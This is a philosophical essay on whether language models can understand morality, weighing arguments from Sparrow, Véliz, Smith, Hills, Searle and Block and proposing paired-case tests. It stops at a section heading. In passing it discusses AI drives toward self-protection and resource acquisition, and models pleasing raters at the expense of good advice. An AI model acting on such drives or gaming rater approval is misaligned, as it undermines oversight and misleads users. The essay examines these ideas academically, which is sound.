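The story is persuasive about Adam, but it is less clear what it shows about the app. If Adam had instead asked an aunt who once had to make the same decision about her husband, and had followed her advice with as little thought, he would have been just as shallow. His mistake was to hand over the decision, which would have been a mistake however well the adviser understood the case.

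Sparrow thinks the aunt would be a better adviser than the app. Her life gives her moral authority, which he describes as the ability to stand behind her words. The same sentence can be profound from a wise person and banal on a tea towel. A machine has not lived through anything, and it has no face or voice that could show us whether it was serious. He concludes that it can advise us only as a book can, and that engineers could at best build "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

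We might listen to the aunt because her experience is evidence that she knows what she is talking about. A long record of good advice could then be evidence too. Sparrow denies that we can calculate reliability in ethics as we can for a mechanic, but he also thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and we do stop asking friends whose advice keeps turning out badly. Or we might listen to her because it is comforting to hear from someone who has been through the same thing. A machine's advice would then lack something valuable, but it could still be right, and the machine could still have understood the problem.

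Sparrow's main objection to machines making moral decisions themselves concerns remorse:

1. A moral decision is a decision *for* someone, who could intelligibly feel remorse about it.
2. It makes no sense to suppose that guilt could blight a machine's life or that forgiveness could transform it.
3. Therefore, a machine's decisions are not decisions for it, and it cannot act ethically.

Few people would dispute the second premise for today's chatbots. The first premise seems right about deciding what to do, but much moral thinking doesn't involve such decisions. When we read that a stranger abandoned his children, we judge that he acted wrongly, and nobody expects us to feel remorse. When chatbots discuss morality, they are mostly doing something closer to this. The argument applies more directly to systems that act on their own, such as those that send emails or reject job applications.

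### Being moved by one's own verdict

Suppose a man says that eating meat is seriously wrong, then orders a steak and eats it without any discomfort. His friends will probably suspect that he did not mean what he said. Motivational internalism implies that they are right, because it holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. On this view, the man could still be sincere if he wanted the steak more than he wanted to act well, but he would have to feel some motivation not to eat it.

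The Australian philosopher Michael Smith defends a qualified version in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, someone who judges that an act is right is either moved to do it or is being practically irrational. This allows for the depressed man who knows that he should visit his mother. A sceptic can use internalism to argue as follows:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is moved not to do it, unless something like depression interferes.
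2. A language model's verdicts do not move it to do or avoid anything.
3. Therefore, a language model's verdicts are not sincere moral judgements.

The second premise depends on what it takes to be moved. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that the most popular theories in the philosophy of action define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. In one of Semler's examples, a woman wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. She need not feel anything in particular to want it. If desires are like this, a chatbot that has learned in post-training to decline requests for help with forgery has something that does part of the job of a desire not to help forgers.

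In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) considers the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's claim that advanced AI systems will develop "basic drives", such as drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. She thinks the word "drive" is misleading because human drives, unlike a machine's goals, influence us through how they feel. She adds that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. If a chess program were morally opposed to its work, she writes, it could at least shut itself down in protest.

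These examples are out of date. Users now argue with chatbots all the time, and sometimes a chatbot changes its answer, though it can be hard to tell whether it responded to the argument or to the user's persistence. Chatbots also refuse requests on moral grounds. Developers trained them to do so, but people also get many of their scruples from others. It would be more worrying if a chatbot's condemnations and refusals were unconnected. Post-training could produce a model that calls forgery wrong because raters liked that answer, and refuses to forge because raters liked that too. Its judgment that forgery is wrong would then play no part in its refusal.

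One of Michael Smith's arguments suggests how to tell the difference. Suppose a woman plans to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that voting for another would be morally better. If she is a good person, she will normally come to want to vote for the other party, and Smith thinks internalism explains this best. Now suppose a user asks a chatbot to help him sign his brother's name on a contract. The chatbot says this would be wrong and declines, and the user then shows it a document in which his brother authorises him to sign. If the chatbot's moral verdict governs its behaviour, both should change. If it agrees that signing is now fine and still declines, or insists that signing is wrong and helps anyway, the verdict and the behaviour are probably separate habits. Whether models act on what they say is an empirical question, and a base model, which would as readily continue the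 story with a forged signature as without one, seems unlikely to pass this test.

### The amoralist

Even if a sceptic is right that a model's verdicts don't move it, the model may still understand them. David Brink objected to internalism by describing the amoralist, a person who knows what is wrong and does not care. Such a man might agree that it is wrong to steal from his grandmother, explain well why it is wrong, and take the money without a qualm. If he is possible, internalism is false, and we could say that an unmoved model, like him, has judged the case correctly and is indifferent to the result.

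Internalists usually reply that the amoralist is not really making a moral judgement. One version of this reply, which goes back to the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, is that the amoralist uses the word "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what people call wrong". Sceptics say something very similar about language models. In Véliz's similar account of psychopaths, they can talk about moral arguments and report what other people think is right and wrong, but have no moral convictions. Semler replies that psychopaths might understand morality and simply be bad people, or might fail as moral agents for another reason, such as poor rational control over their behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about which description fits, so psychopaths are weak evidence for either side.

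The scholar who knows kosher law but does not keep it is a clearer example of someone who speaks in inverted commas, and she may understand the law better than many people who follow it. So the inverted-commas reply entails that a speaker is reporting on a code without saying whether anyone should follow it, but not that the speaker understands the code poorly.

Brink's answer for the moral case was that the amoralist can disagree with everyone around him. He might think his whole town is wrong about how it treats farm animals, and not care about that either. He can't then be using "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong", since the people around him don't call it wrong. This suggests a test for whether someone is making moral judgements or speaking only in inverted commas, which is whether he can still ask if people are right once he knows what they think.

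Language models could seem to pass the test just by reporting current opinion. A chatbot will say that most people in some past society accepted slavery and that they were wrong, but almost everyone now agrees with this. A model would be more impressive if it criticised an opinion that is still common and gave reasons that withstood scrutiny. Even then, it may have learned the criticism from dissenters' books and forum posts, so the test would have to use a question on which there was little dissent to copy.

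Michael Smith doubts that fluent use of moral words can settle whether a speaker has mastered them. He asks us to imagine a woman, blind from birth, who wears a device on her skin that lets her feel the colours of objects. She applies colour words as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers say that she has fully mastered them, and others say that she has not, because she has never seen a colour. Her reliability can't settle their dispute, because both sides already accept it. Similarly, Smith thinks, we can't show that the amoralist has mastered the word "wrong" by showing that he always uses it correctly.

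Semler discusses nearly the same case, from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno. Rodogno argues that a blind person with a device that detects light frequencies would miss the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look, and that someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and can even study why, so it would be strange to say that she has no concept of blue. This is convincing up to a point, but Smith could agree that she has some concept of blue and deny that it is the same as ours.

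Smith therefore relies on the voter, whose motivation followed her change of mind. Brink's side can explain this by supposing that she had always wanted to do what was right, whatever that turned out to be. Smith objects that this gives a good person the wrong motive. He thinks a good person cares directly about her friends and about justice, and that caring only about rightness as such would be a kind of fetish. Semler's imaginary nonconscious agent, which believes that helping a stranger is right and desires to do what is right, has the motive Smith criticises. But wanting to do the right thing seems ordinary when we are unsure what it is, and Semler adds that the agent could also want other people to be well off.

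Some philosophers accept a weaker internalism, on which moral words have to be connected to motivation in a community but not in each of its speakers. An amoralist can then use "wrong" with its normal meaning because most people around him are moved by it. If this is correct, the same could be true of a language model. It learned the word from writers who mostly did care, and the word would keep its meaning whether or not the model cares. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller would object that the amoralist has met the people he talks about, while the model was trained only on their text.

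### Whether understanding pain requires having felt it

Véliz's main argument is about feeling. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and sometimes betray its friends, and would never feel empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that we can conceive of such creatures but that we can't coherently regard them as moral agents, and that existing algorithms resemble them in some respects. Her argument is roughly this:

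1. Acting for a moral reason requires valuing something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Therefore, algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Suppose you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain and so does not know what you mean. For a machine that feels nothing, she writes, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, so someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

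She acknowledges that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it about rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says algorithms have feelings. What language models say about their feelings is weak evidence that they have any, since they learned to write by predicting the words of people who have feelings.

Semler accepts that a being without consciousness would not know what pain feels like, but argues that it could know everything else about pain. It could know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. That seems to be enough to work out one's obligations. Semler points out that nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we can still understand why it is wrong to harm one. A person who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. And a person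 with depression might reasonably object if someone who has only been ordinarily sad claims to know what it is like.

These examples show that moral understanding can extend far beyond our own experience. But everyone in them is conscious and has presumably felt some pain, which is all that Véliz requires. Semler concedes this, and also that the claim about beings with no experience is partly speculative, because no such being with moral understanding exists. Semler then asks why a small amount of experience should make so much difference. If a stubbed toe does not teach us what depression is like, why should we need one to understand that depression is bad?

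Véliz could answer that the stubbed toe teaches us what it is for something to be bad for someone, and that we learn from other people how bad other things are. This is plausible, and it would explain why a little experience could be enough. But it is hard to say what a being without this knowledge would get wrong. A model can learn from human writing that kidney stones are worse than a stubbed toe, and that humiliation can hurt more than either. A zombie would by definition give the same verdicts as a person. So if feeling matters, it affects whether a verdict counts as understanding rather than which verdict is given, and no test of verdicts could detect its absence.

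Véliz also argues that moral motivation requires feeling. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move us to act morally and that we also need passions. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people act only for their own benefit, which in its hedonistic form means their own pleasure. People sometimes help others because it is right, whatever they expect to feel. This reply misses Véliz's point, which is that feeling makes other people's suffering matter to us, not that we help them in order to feel good. Semler's better reply is that the popular modern version of Hume's theory requires a desire but does not require the desire to feel like anything.

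Another argument about reasons comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that it would be wrong to use such weapons even if they made moral decisions as well as people do. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, their objection is that a weapon cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, whom we would feel uneasy about sending to war even if he never broke a rule.

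The comparison depends on our reaction to the sociopath, and part of that reaction may be fear of what he will do next. If we were certain that he would always spare civilians, it would be harder to say what was wrong with sending him. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, write that critics "have had difficulty explaining" why it matters so much whether a machine or a person does the killing. Others reply that such weapons might save human lives, an argument that *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* discusses. Neither side needs to settle whether a machine could understand that killing is wrong.

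Purves and his co-authors also argue that morality is not codifiable, meaning that no set of rules captures it, and that programmers therefore can't program moral judgement. Véliz agrees. She imagines a programmer who tells a robot not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be another case he hadn't thought of.

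This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but Semler rightly points out that it concerns how people program machines, not whether machines are conscious. It also applies poorly to language models. Nobody gives them a list of exceptions, and any current chatbot will say that it is fine to vaccinate a crying child. A version of the problem returns in post-training, where raters' approval is a proxy for good advice. But a model that felt pain could also learn to please its raters at the expense of good advice.

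### Responsibility, trust and appearances

Some of what sceptics say about caring is more convincing as an argument about responsibility. Véliz describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality US colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. Such an algorithm does not wonder whether it is right to prey on these people. If we blamed it, she argues, we would let off the people who designed and used it. Punishing it would also be pointless, because prison is a punishment only for someone who values freedom.

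This is a strong reason not to hold a chatbot responsible when its advice does harm, but it is not a reason to think that the chatbot misunderstood the advice. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work even if the employee knew it was wrong, and a company could likewise be responsible for a model that understood morality. Blame might also have uses besides punishment. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, military robots will certainly make mistakes, and a useful one would have to recognise when people were blaming it and respond appropriately. A robot could do this without suffering, as long as the blame changed what it did next.

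Trust is more complicated, because it depends partly on what people would feel if they let us down. A friend who would be ashamed to give away our secret has a reason to keep it even when nobody would find out. With a chatbot, we have to rely on its training and on the company that runs it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that robots which followed moral rules without any emotions would be like psychopaths, and might be dangerous. But he also pointed out that we never have proof of what other people feel and go by how they appear. He suggested that robots which convincingly appeared to have emotions might be good enough for our moral dealings with them.

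Sparrow agrees that we do not normally infer other people's feelings from evidence. We see remorse in a person's face and in how she behaves afterwards. But he thinks this works only among creatures with expressive bodies who share our daily lives. With machines, he argues, doubt always remains because no output could show that their remorse was real, and if we can't tell real remorse from fake, we have no grounds for attributing it to them.

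For chatbots, Sparrow seems to have the stronger argument in this disagreement. A chatbot's apology for bad advice is often well written because the model learned from many apologies. If a friend apologised, we could see whether she was more careful next time, but a chatbot with no record of the conversation would give the next person the same advice and apologise again if that person complained.

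## The reply that sensitivity to moral reasons is enough

A functionalist can agree that a chatbot's apology is empty and still think that the chatbot understood why its advice was bad. Functionalism defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that the sound of rain tends to produce and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. States of neurons can play this role, and perhaps the numbers inside a computer could too, just as a clock can run on springs, quartz or dripping water.

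Applied to morality, the argument runs:

1. Understanding morality is having certain abilities, such as noticing which facts bear on what someone should do and judging the case accordingly.
2. A system that does these things reliably, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, has those abilities.
3. Therefore, a system that does these things reliably understands morality, whatever its parts and however it learned.

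The conclusion implies that training on next-token prediction does not in itself prevent a model from understanding morality. It doesn't imply that any existing model understands morality, since perhaps no model does these things reliably. What a model was trained on still matters, because good answers to questions it has already seen are weak evidence of understanding. But if a student does well on questions that nobody could have shown her, it would be odd to deny that she understands the subject just because she learned it from past papers.

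Functionalists disagree about what belongs in the definition of a mental state. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that we cannot use functionalism to decide whether AI systems have beliefs until we specify the role a belief plays. If we take that role from common sense, language agents probably have beliefs. These agents are programs that keep written notes of their beliefs and plans and use a language model to act on them. Their designers intend the notes to work much as common sense says beliefs do. Psychofunctionalists instead take the role from scientific psychology, and they may exclude language agents because the internal workings of these systems are so unlike ours. Moral understanding raises the same question of definition. If the definition includes feeling guilty, a language model may fail to meet it whatever its moral verdicts are. So a functionalist has to defend the claim that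 moral understanding is a set of abilities, and the most useful accounts of those abilities come from philosophers who were writing about people.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills (2009) argued that understanding why an act is wrong takes more than knowing why it is wrong. She listed six abilities that she thinks are each necessary for this understanding, and she suspects that all six together are enough, as long as the explanation of why the act is wrong is true. Paulina Sliwa (2017) quotes the list in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* before criticising it.

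Suppose Ruth has borrowed her brother's car and promised to return it by six, because he drives it to his night shift. At half past five a friend phones from the station and asks for a lift. The friend could easily afford a taxi. If Ruth goes, her brother will lose a night's pay. She goes. Let's assume that this was wrong, because her brother was relying on her promise and her friend's need was small. Someone who understands why it was wrong can do the following:

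1. Follow another person's explanation. When the brother says that he turned down a colleague's offer of a lift because Ruth had promised him the car, she sees how this makes her lateness worse.
2. Explain it in her own words, for example by saying that he was counting on her and the friend had another way home.
3. Reach the verdict from the reasons. If we tell her about the promise, the shift and the taxi, but not whether Ruth did wrong, she concludes that Ruth did.
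4. Reach the verdict in a similar case from the reasons there. If Ruth keeps a neighbour's ladder, which he needs for a paid job, so that a friend can hang a picture, she concludes that this is wrong too.
5. Supply the reasons, given the verdict. Told only that Ruth was wrong to keep the car, she picks out the promise and the shift, and ignores the colour of the car.
6. Supply the reasons for the verdict in a similar case. Told that it was wrong to keep the ladder, she mentions the neighbour's job.

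The similar cases are meant to exclude people who have merely accepted an explanation. In Hills's own example, Mary tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Hills thinks that Eleanor now knows why it is wrong, if Mary is right, but that she can't say what follows for fish or well-treated farm animals. Similarly, someone might repeat that Ruth broke a promise without noticing that the broken promise hardly matters if her brother has the night off.

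Sceptics suspect that language models are like Eleanor. A model has been trained on countless explanations of why acts are wrong, so we would expect it to explain verdicts well. We would learn more from whether it draws the right conclusion about an unfamiliar case. Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning in a similar way, into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these, and recommending an action accordingly. They found that even small models, when asked to write a checklist for a dilemma, covered 81 to 86% of what philosophers had listed. Their own analyses of the dilemmas scored only 54 to 58% against the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar take the checklists as evidence of what a model knows and the analyses as evidence of whether it can organise that knowledge into an answer, and Hills would want both the knowledge and the ability to organise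 it.

### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa thinks Hills's list leaves out people with deep moral understanding. She imagines Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation because she responds to what matters in it. If we ask Julie to justify herself, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa also quotes George Orwell's account of watching a prisoner on his way to the gallows in Burma step aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell writes that he saw at that moment how wrong it is to cut short a healthy life, a conclusion he had not reasoned his way to.

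On Sliwa's own account, moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, including knowledge of why an act is wrong as well as that it is wrong. She compares it to perfect pitch, the ability to tell which note someone is playing. A person with good moral understanding can still be mistaken about the death penalty because someone has misled her about how courts apply it. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* (2025) notes that on this view even a gut feeling that something is wrong can be an instance of moral understanding.

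A functionalist will agree with much of Sliwa's account. She thinks that perception, imagination, emotion and reasoning can all produce moral knowledge, and that the mixture may differ from person to person. Someone with weak emotional responses can make up for them by becoming a better reasoner. A functionalist could easily extend this to a system that reasons well and has no emotional responses at all, but Sliwa might not. She treats knowledge as a mental state, so her account covers a model only if the model has mental states. She also thinks that some wrongs are hard to appreciate fully without having undergone something similar, such as the isolation of a victim of domestic violence.

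Her account also gives us reason to put less weight on a model's explanations. A mimic would be the reverse of Julie, who understands but cannot explain. Sliwa says that a person's skill in explaining moral verdicts can be excellent evidence of moral understanding, which is plausible because few people become good at it without caring about the subject. Language models learned to write explanations from other people's explanations, so their skill is weaker evidence. It would be better to test a model as we would test for perfect pitch, by presenting cases and counting how many it gets right.

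Samuel Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on understanding why an act is right or wrong. He offers a complementary account, on which we understand how a fact supports an action. Ruth would understand how her brother's shift counts in favour of driving home, even if she never thinks of it in terms of right and wrong. This is very close to saying that she is sensitive to moral reasons.

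### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

Suppose Ruth sees that she ought to drive home but picks up her friend anyway. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish the ability to recognise reasons, which they call receptivity, from the ability to act on them, which they call reactivity. On their theory, a person is morally responsible for an act only if the process that led to it has enough of both.

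They require more of a person's ability to recognise reasons than of her ability to act on them. The reasons she recognises must form an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral. If Ruth would accept a sprained ankle as a reason to break her promise but not a heart attack, we would doubt that she understood why the ankle was a reason. The requirement on action is only that some sufficient reason would have led the person to act differently. If it were stricter, weak-willed people would never be responsible for anything.

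A chatbot's verdict on Ruth shows at most that it recognises reasons. To find out whether it also reacts to them, we have to see what it does when it can act, for example when it has access to someone's email. Fischer and Ravizza also assess the particular process behind an act, rather than the person as a whole. By that standard, if a chatbot's verdicts and its behaviour come from separate processes, good results on ethical questions are weak evidence of what it will do when it is booking flights.

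One part of the theory is less helpful to functionalists because it makes a system's history matter. Fischer and Ravizza think the process must be the agent's own, and that it becomes so through the agent's history of taking responsibility for it. But they are explaining when someone deserves praise or blame, so a functionalist about understanding can borrow the distinction without that condition.

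### Who says this about AI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, comes closest to the full argument, although he is writing about understanding in general. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) describes his conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. When he said he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke, LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball and it broke, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin. He concludes that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", and that until we can tell real understanding from fake, we should stop talking about the fake kind.

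This is a fair challenge, but in ethics we can partly meet it. If a model condemns Ruth because of her brother's shift, its verdict should change when we give him the night off. If it condemns her because the message sounds angry, the verdict should change when we rewrite the message calmly. It seems reasonable to call the first real sensitivity to the case and the second fake. Agüera y Arcas himself says that LaMDA was "bullshitting" when it named Crete as its favourite island, and adds that such claims may be hard to distinguish from reality if the system keeps them consistent. But a moral verdict, unlike a preference for Crete, can be wrong even if the model gives it consistently.

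Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They check whether language models meet the conditions set by the leading philosophical theories of mental representation, such as that a system's internal states carry information about the world and affect what the system does. They conclude that models do represent the world. But they think having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those suggestive but inconclusive. If they are right, existing models have what it takes to recognise reasons, but it is unclear whether they have what it takes to react to them.

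Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, draw the much bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from the observation that it understands our questions and answers them. If something keeps answering questions on a subject correctly, they argue, it knows about that subject, and if it knows things, it has beliefs. Answering is also an action, on their view, and actions involve intentions and goals. They mention in a footnote that one could extend the argument to virtues and vices, but don't do so.

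They deny that they are functionalists, because they treat what ChatGPT says as strong evidence that it has mental states, not as what having mental states consists in. This avoids some of the objections below, but it makes their argument depend more on the quality of the evidence. An ordinary user who asks about her brother and her car sees one fluent answer. She seldom asks again without mentioning her brother's shift, so she usually cannot tell whether the shift affected the answer. Even if she is right that the chatbot understood her question, her impression may be poor evidence that it weighed her reasons.

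Cappelen and Dever also reply to the claim that a language model is just autocomplete, which is another instance of the redescription fallacy. A more careful critic might add that autocompletion explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that they don't. But the critic could claim only that autocompletion explains the text models produce, and that we shouldn't suppose models understand if we can explain the text without that. This argument assumes nothing about whether models understand, though it does require the critic to explain the text in some detail, which Cappelen and Dever rightly say nobody can yet do.

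Matthew Brophy applies a similar standard but rejects the conclusion. His *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes ten criteria for deciding whether to use a language model where its decisions matter morally, including sensitivity to context, openness to correction and the ability to criticise mistaken norms. He defines moral competence as reliable behaviour, but he assumes throughout that models understand nothing. He even accepts the comparison with an actor who portrays virtue without having it, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. So we can agree that sensitivity to moral reasons is enough for trust without agreeing that it is enough for understanding. However, Brophy does not argue for his assumption about understanding, and mostly cites John Searle for it.

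### Two rates

What would it take for a system to be reliably sensitive to moral reasons? One way to make this exact is to collect pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. In some pairs the difference is morally relevant and should reverse the verdict, as when Ruth's brother has the night off. In the others it is irrelevant, as when her friend phones from the library instead of the station. We can then calculate two rates:

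tracking rate = right changes of verdict ÷ pairs with a relevant difference

holding rate = unchanged verdicts ÷ pairs with an irrelevant difference

A change counts as right if the system gives the correct verdict on both versions. The holding rate is 100% minus the flip rate on the irrelevant pairs.

A system can easily score high on one rate without scoring high on the other. One that calls every act wrong has a holding rate of 100% and a tracking rate of zero. Tossing a coin for each verdict would on average give a holding rate of 50% and a tracking rate of 25%, because tracking requires both tosses to come out right.

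Suppose a tester tries two systems on 100 pairs of each kind. The numbers here are invented.

| System | Verdict changes rightly (relevant difference) | Verdict holds (irrelevant difference) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| B | 35 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

System A correctly excuses Ruth when her brother has the night off, but it also excuses her when the question is politely worded. System B has learned that breaking promises is wrong and condemns her in almost every case, even when her friend has phoned because she can't breathe. A single average would give A 75% and B 66%, making A look like the better judge of moral reasons.

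But the average depends on having equal numbers of each kind of pair. Suppose that in everyday use only 20 in every 100 differences between cases are relevant. System A would rightly change its verdict in about 18 of those 20 cases and wrongly change it in about 34 of the other 80, so only about a third of its changes would be for a moral reason. System B would rightly change its verdict 7 times and wrongly about twice. Its changes would usually be for a good reason, but it would miss 13 of the 20 relevant differences.

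The tester also needs to know how often A's verdict changes by chance. If A gives a different verdict 6% of the time when she repeats the same question, then only about 36 of its 42 points of instability are due to the irrelevant facts. The other 6 or so are due to chance, which might be just as troubling for someone who wanted advice.

On this definition, a system is reliably sensitive to moral reasons when both rates are high on cases it could not have memorised. A model could meet or fail this standard, which includes no conditions about motives or feelings.

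### The Chinese room

Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of good answers is enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, he argued, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding either.

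Suppose the people outside ask about Ruth. The man in the room may understand promises and have firm opinions about them, but this doesn't affect the answer because he doesn't know that the question is about a promise. If the answer is sensible, it is because of the rulebook.

The usual functionalist reply is that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and follow them in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle thought he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can reply that the man's head would now contain two sets of abilities, one of which includes understanding Chinese, though he could not report this in English. This sounds strange, but the idea of a man memorising rules for answering any question in Chinese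 is strange too.

I think Searle's argument casts more doubt on the word "understanding" than on the claim about moral reasons. If the answers about Ruth change when her brother has the night off, and stay the same when the friend phones from the library, something in the room tracks the brother's shift. Searle can deny that this amounts to knowing what a shift is, but he has to accept that the answers depend on the shift, because that is part of the story. A functionalist could give up the word "understanding" and still have a system that responds to the right facts, which is all Brophy wants.

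Cappelen and Dever think we should ignore the Chinese room. They say that hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and taken it to understand them, and that our reaction to an odd story about a man with a rulebook is very weak evidence by comparison. On their view, such stories show only that good answers could be misleading. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him of murder, and the mere possibility that he is innocent does not make us less confident.

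This is a good reply to a bare possibility, but sceptics about moral understanding also have evidence. Kilov and colleagues describe research from 2022 in which language models achieved "superhuman" scores on collections of ethical questions but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The researchers could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content. This is more like learning that people whom the police found in Jones's position have often turned out to be innocent. The models were much weaker than today's, so the finding may no longer hold, but we would need new experiments to find out.

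### The look-up table

The machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which has a stored answer for everything, is a harder problem for the two rates. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in a fixed time, such as an hour. In principle, programmers could list them all and store those in which one side replies sensibly throughout. Whatever a person typed, the machine would find a stored conversation that began that way and send the next line. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

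The machine could score perfectly on both rates. It would condemn Ruth when her brother has a shift and excuse her when he does not, because the programmers, who had all the moral understanding, would have stored both replies. So if sensitivity to moral reasons means only giving the right answers, it isn't enough for understanding.

A functionalist can accept this, because functionalism is about internal states as well as behaviour. In someone who understands the case, the same belief about the brother's shift affects her verdict on Ruth, her guess about why he is angry and her suggestion that Ruth should pay him back. Block's machine has no such state. Its lines about the shift are connected only because the same programmers chose them. Some philosophers prefer to accept that such a machine could be intelligent. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an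 artefact can have a conscious, intelligent mind if its inputs and outputs are related as a human brain's are, regardless of what goes on inside. That seems to commit him to saying that a large enough table could think.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because a table covering every combination of just 300 yes-or-no facts would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model that copes with many unfamiliar cases must therefore be doing something other than looking them up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that shows what this could be. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. There are too many possible games to memorise, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers found that they could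 read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate of only 1.7%, so learning to predict moves had led it to keep track of the board.

Othello has exact rules, and the board determines which moves are legal. Moral writing is less regular, and a model might predict it fairly well by tracking tone. So the experiment shows that a model trained on text need not be a look-up table, but it doesn't show that such a model tracks promises.

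### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A shopkeeper may give correct change only because he fears losing customers. Similarly, a model might condemn Ruth only because the word "promised" appears in the question. Kilov and colleagues make this point about Delphi, a system that predicts common moral intuitions well but, they think, lacks the deeper competence that moral reasoning requires.

The two rates can expose such shortcuts if the tester chooses the pairs well. Suppose the brother tells Ruth at five o'clock that he has swapped shifts and she can keep the car. The word "promised" is still there, but Ruth is no longer doing anything wrong, so a model that relies on the word will fail this test. However, the tester can only catch the shortcuts she thinks of, and a model might rely on another clue that happens to go with the right answer in every pair she has written.

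Brophy replies that people are not so different. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have found that people often reach a moral verdict intuitively and think up reasons afterwards. Brophy therefore accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", in which a model's explanation justifies its verdict well but does not describe how the model reached it. He is probably right that we shouldn't demand more accurate explanations from models than from people. But someone can respond to the right reasons and describe them badly, as Julie does. A sound confabulation doesn't answer the objection that a model's verdicts may not depend on the right reasons at all.

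### How reliable is reliable enough

No person would score 100% on both rates. Cappelen and Dever think it is a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mental capacities. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody doubts that they have minds. So a few arbitrary verdicts do not show that a model has no moral understanding. Any line between having it and lacking it will also be somewhat arbitrary. It seems better to say, as Sliwa does, that moral understanding comes in degrees.

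The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A person too easily moved by a sad story makes errors we can understand and predict. But if a model excuses Ruth when the question ends with a full stop and condemns her when it doesn't, even a few such errors should worry us, because they suggest its correct verdicts may depend on similar accidents. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern helps distinguish these two kinds of error.

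Whether to rely on a model is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the model will do. Suppose a chatbot with a holding rate of 99% answers a million moral questions a day, each with some irrelevant detail that could sway it. Each day, it will give about 10,000 people a different verdict because of that detail. A human adviser with a holding rate of 95% would mislead far fewer people because she sees fewer. Her mistakes would also differ from those of other advisers, whereas copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

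According to UAB, May and his co-authors wrote that moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Functionalists usually argue in the other direction, from reliable performance to competence. Both inferences can be right, since we can test a model on a few thousand pairs, infer that it responds to the relevant facts, and use this to predict how it will behave in untested cases. How far we can trust the inference depends on how varied the pairs are.

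### Who decides which facts are relevant

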